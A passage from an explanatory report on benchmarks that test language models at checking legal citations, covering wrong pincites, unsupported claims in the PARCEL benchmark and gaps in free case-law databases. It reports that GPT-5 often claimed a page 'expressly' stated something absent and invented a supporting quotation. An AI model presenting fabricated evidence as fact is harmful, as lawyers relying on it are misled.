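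Some of the apparent false alarms were real mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the original briefs. Liu and colleagues corrected the answer key after reviewing GPT-5's flags. This may slightly favor GPT-5, because real mistakes that only other systems flagged would still count as false alarms.

### Checking whether the source supports the claim

Two other tests give the model the source, so it only has to read. *Is this Citation on Point?* took citations from US court opinions and briefs and replaced some with wrong ones. Fourteen model configurations detected 93% to 100% of the replacements that cited an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they detected 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

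GPT-5's explanations suggest why it accepted wrong pages. In about two thirds of these cases, it claimed that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" stated something that wasn't there. One citation was for a rule that courts must read a company's statements in context. The page supplied was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City, but GPT-5 accepted it and produced a supporting quotation that did not appear on the page. This explanation would have misled a lawyer who relied on it instead of opening the case.

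An ordinary text search could have caught many of these errors. Of the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted for a direct quotation, 92% did not contain the quoted words. Telling the models to look for the quoted words, and not to accept a page just because it covered the same topic, raised GPT-5's recall on court opinions from 55.5% to 68.8%. It also raised the share of sound citations that GPT-5 rejected from 11.6% to 16.9%.

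True recall may be somewhat higher than these figures because a wrong page can support a statement by chance. Legal analysts agreed with the expected labels 84% to 88% of the time in a sample of 23 citations per dataset.

*When Citations Mislead?* reports much better results. Its benchmark, PARCEL, has 3,396 short claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court. The relevant decision supports a quarter of the claims, contradicts half, and does not address the rest. Seven models read the full decision before labeling each claim. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, and all but one reached at least 90%.

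The models had more trouble detecting claims that the decision did not mention than claims it contradicted. They accepted 15.4% of the unmentioned claims as supported, but 4.3% of the contradicted ones. For Dana, "*Moss* held that houseboats are not dwellings," which contradicts the decision, would be easier to catch than "*Moss* requires interest on late deposits," which the decision does not mention. The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, was right 81% of the time overall but accepted nearly half of the claims with no support. Models had the most trouble with claims that added a plausible precedent the court had not cited.

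This may also explain why the two tests' results differ so much. A wrong page from the right case usually discusses the right subject without containing the statement, so the model has to detect that the statement is missing. In PARCEL, half of the claims conflict with a passage the model can find.

PARCEL also has weaknesses. A model wrote the claims, guided by real examples that Gemini 3 Flash had extracted, which may have given Gemini 3 Flash an advantage. Some labels are debatable. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gave only the number of the traffic law that makes this a crime, so PARCEL's label was "not found", but a lawyer who knew the statute could reasonably call the claim supported.

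### What a checker cannot look up

Even a perfect reader can't check an opinion without access to it. US court opinions are in the public domain, but no free service has all of them. The federal courts' system charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search. Of the 27,949 different citations that Liu and colleagues collected from older briefs, 2,854 (10%) were missing from CourtListener, mostly because the citations used Westlaw's or Lexis's numbering.

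If a database lacks about 10% of real citations, and every citation missing from it is counted as false, a brief in which 5% of citations are false would appear to have nearly 15%. About two thirds of the citations counted as false would be real. The rate of such false alarms depends on the model. The test excerpts contained 132 real citations that could not be found in CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed 40 of the 132 from other sources, such as later opinions that cited the same case.

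Missing page numbers help explain the poor results on pincites. About 20% of the opinions the systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, and page numbers often come from commercial publishers. CourtListener also doesn't show whether a case is still good law, so a checker that relied on it alone would approve a citation to *Moss* even after the Arden Supreme Court had overruled the case.

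Such gaps matter less in Canada, where the free service CanLII has nearly all court decisions since 2001. A tribunal there said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search".
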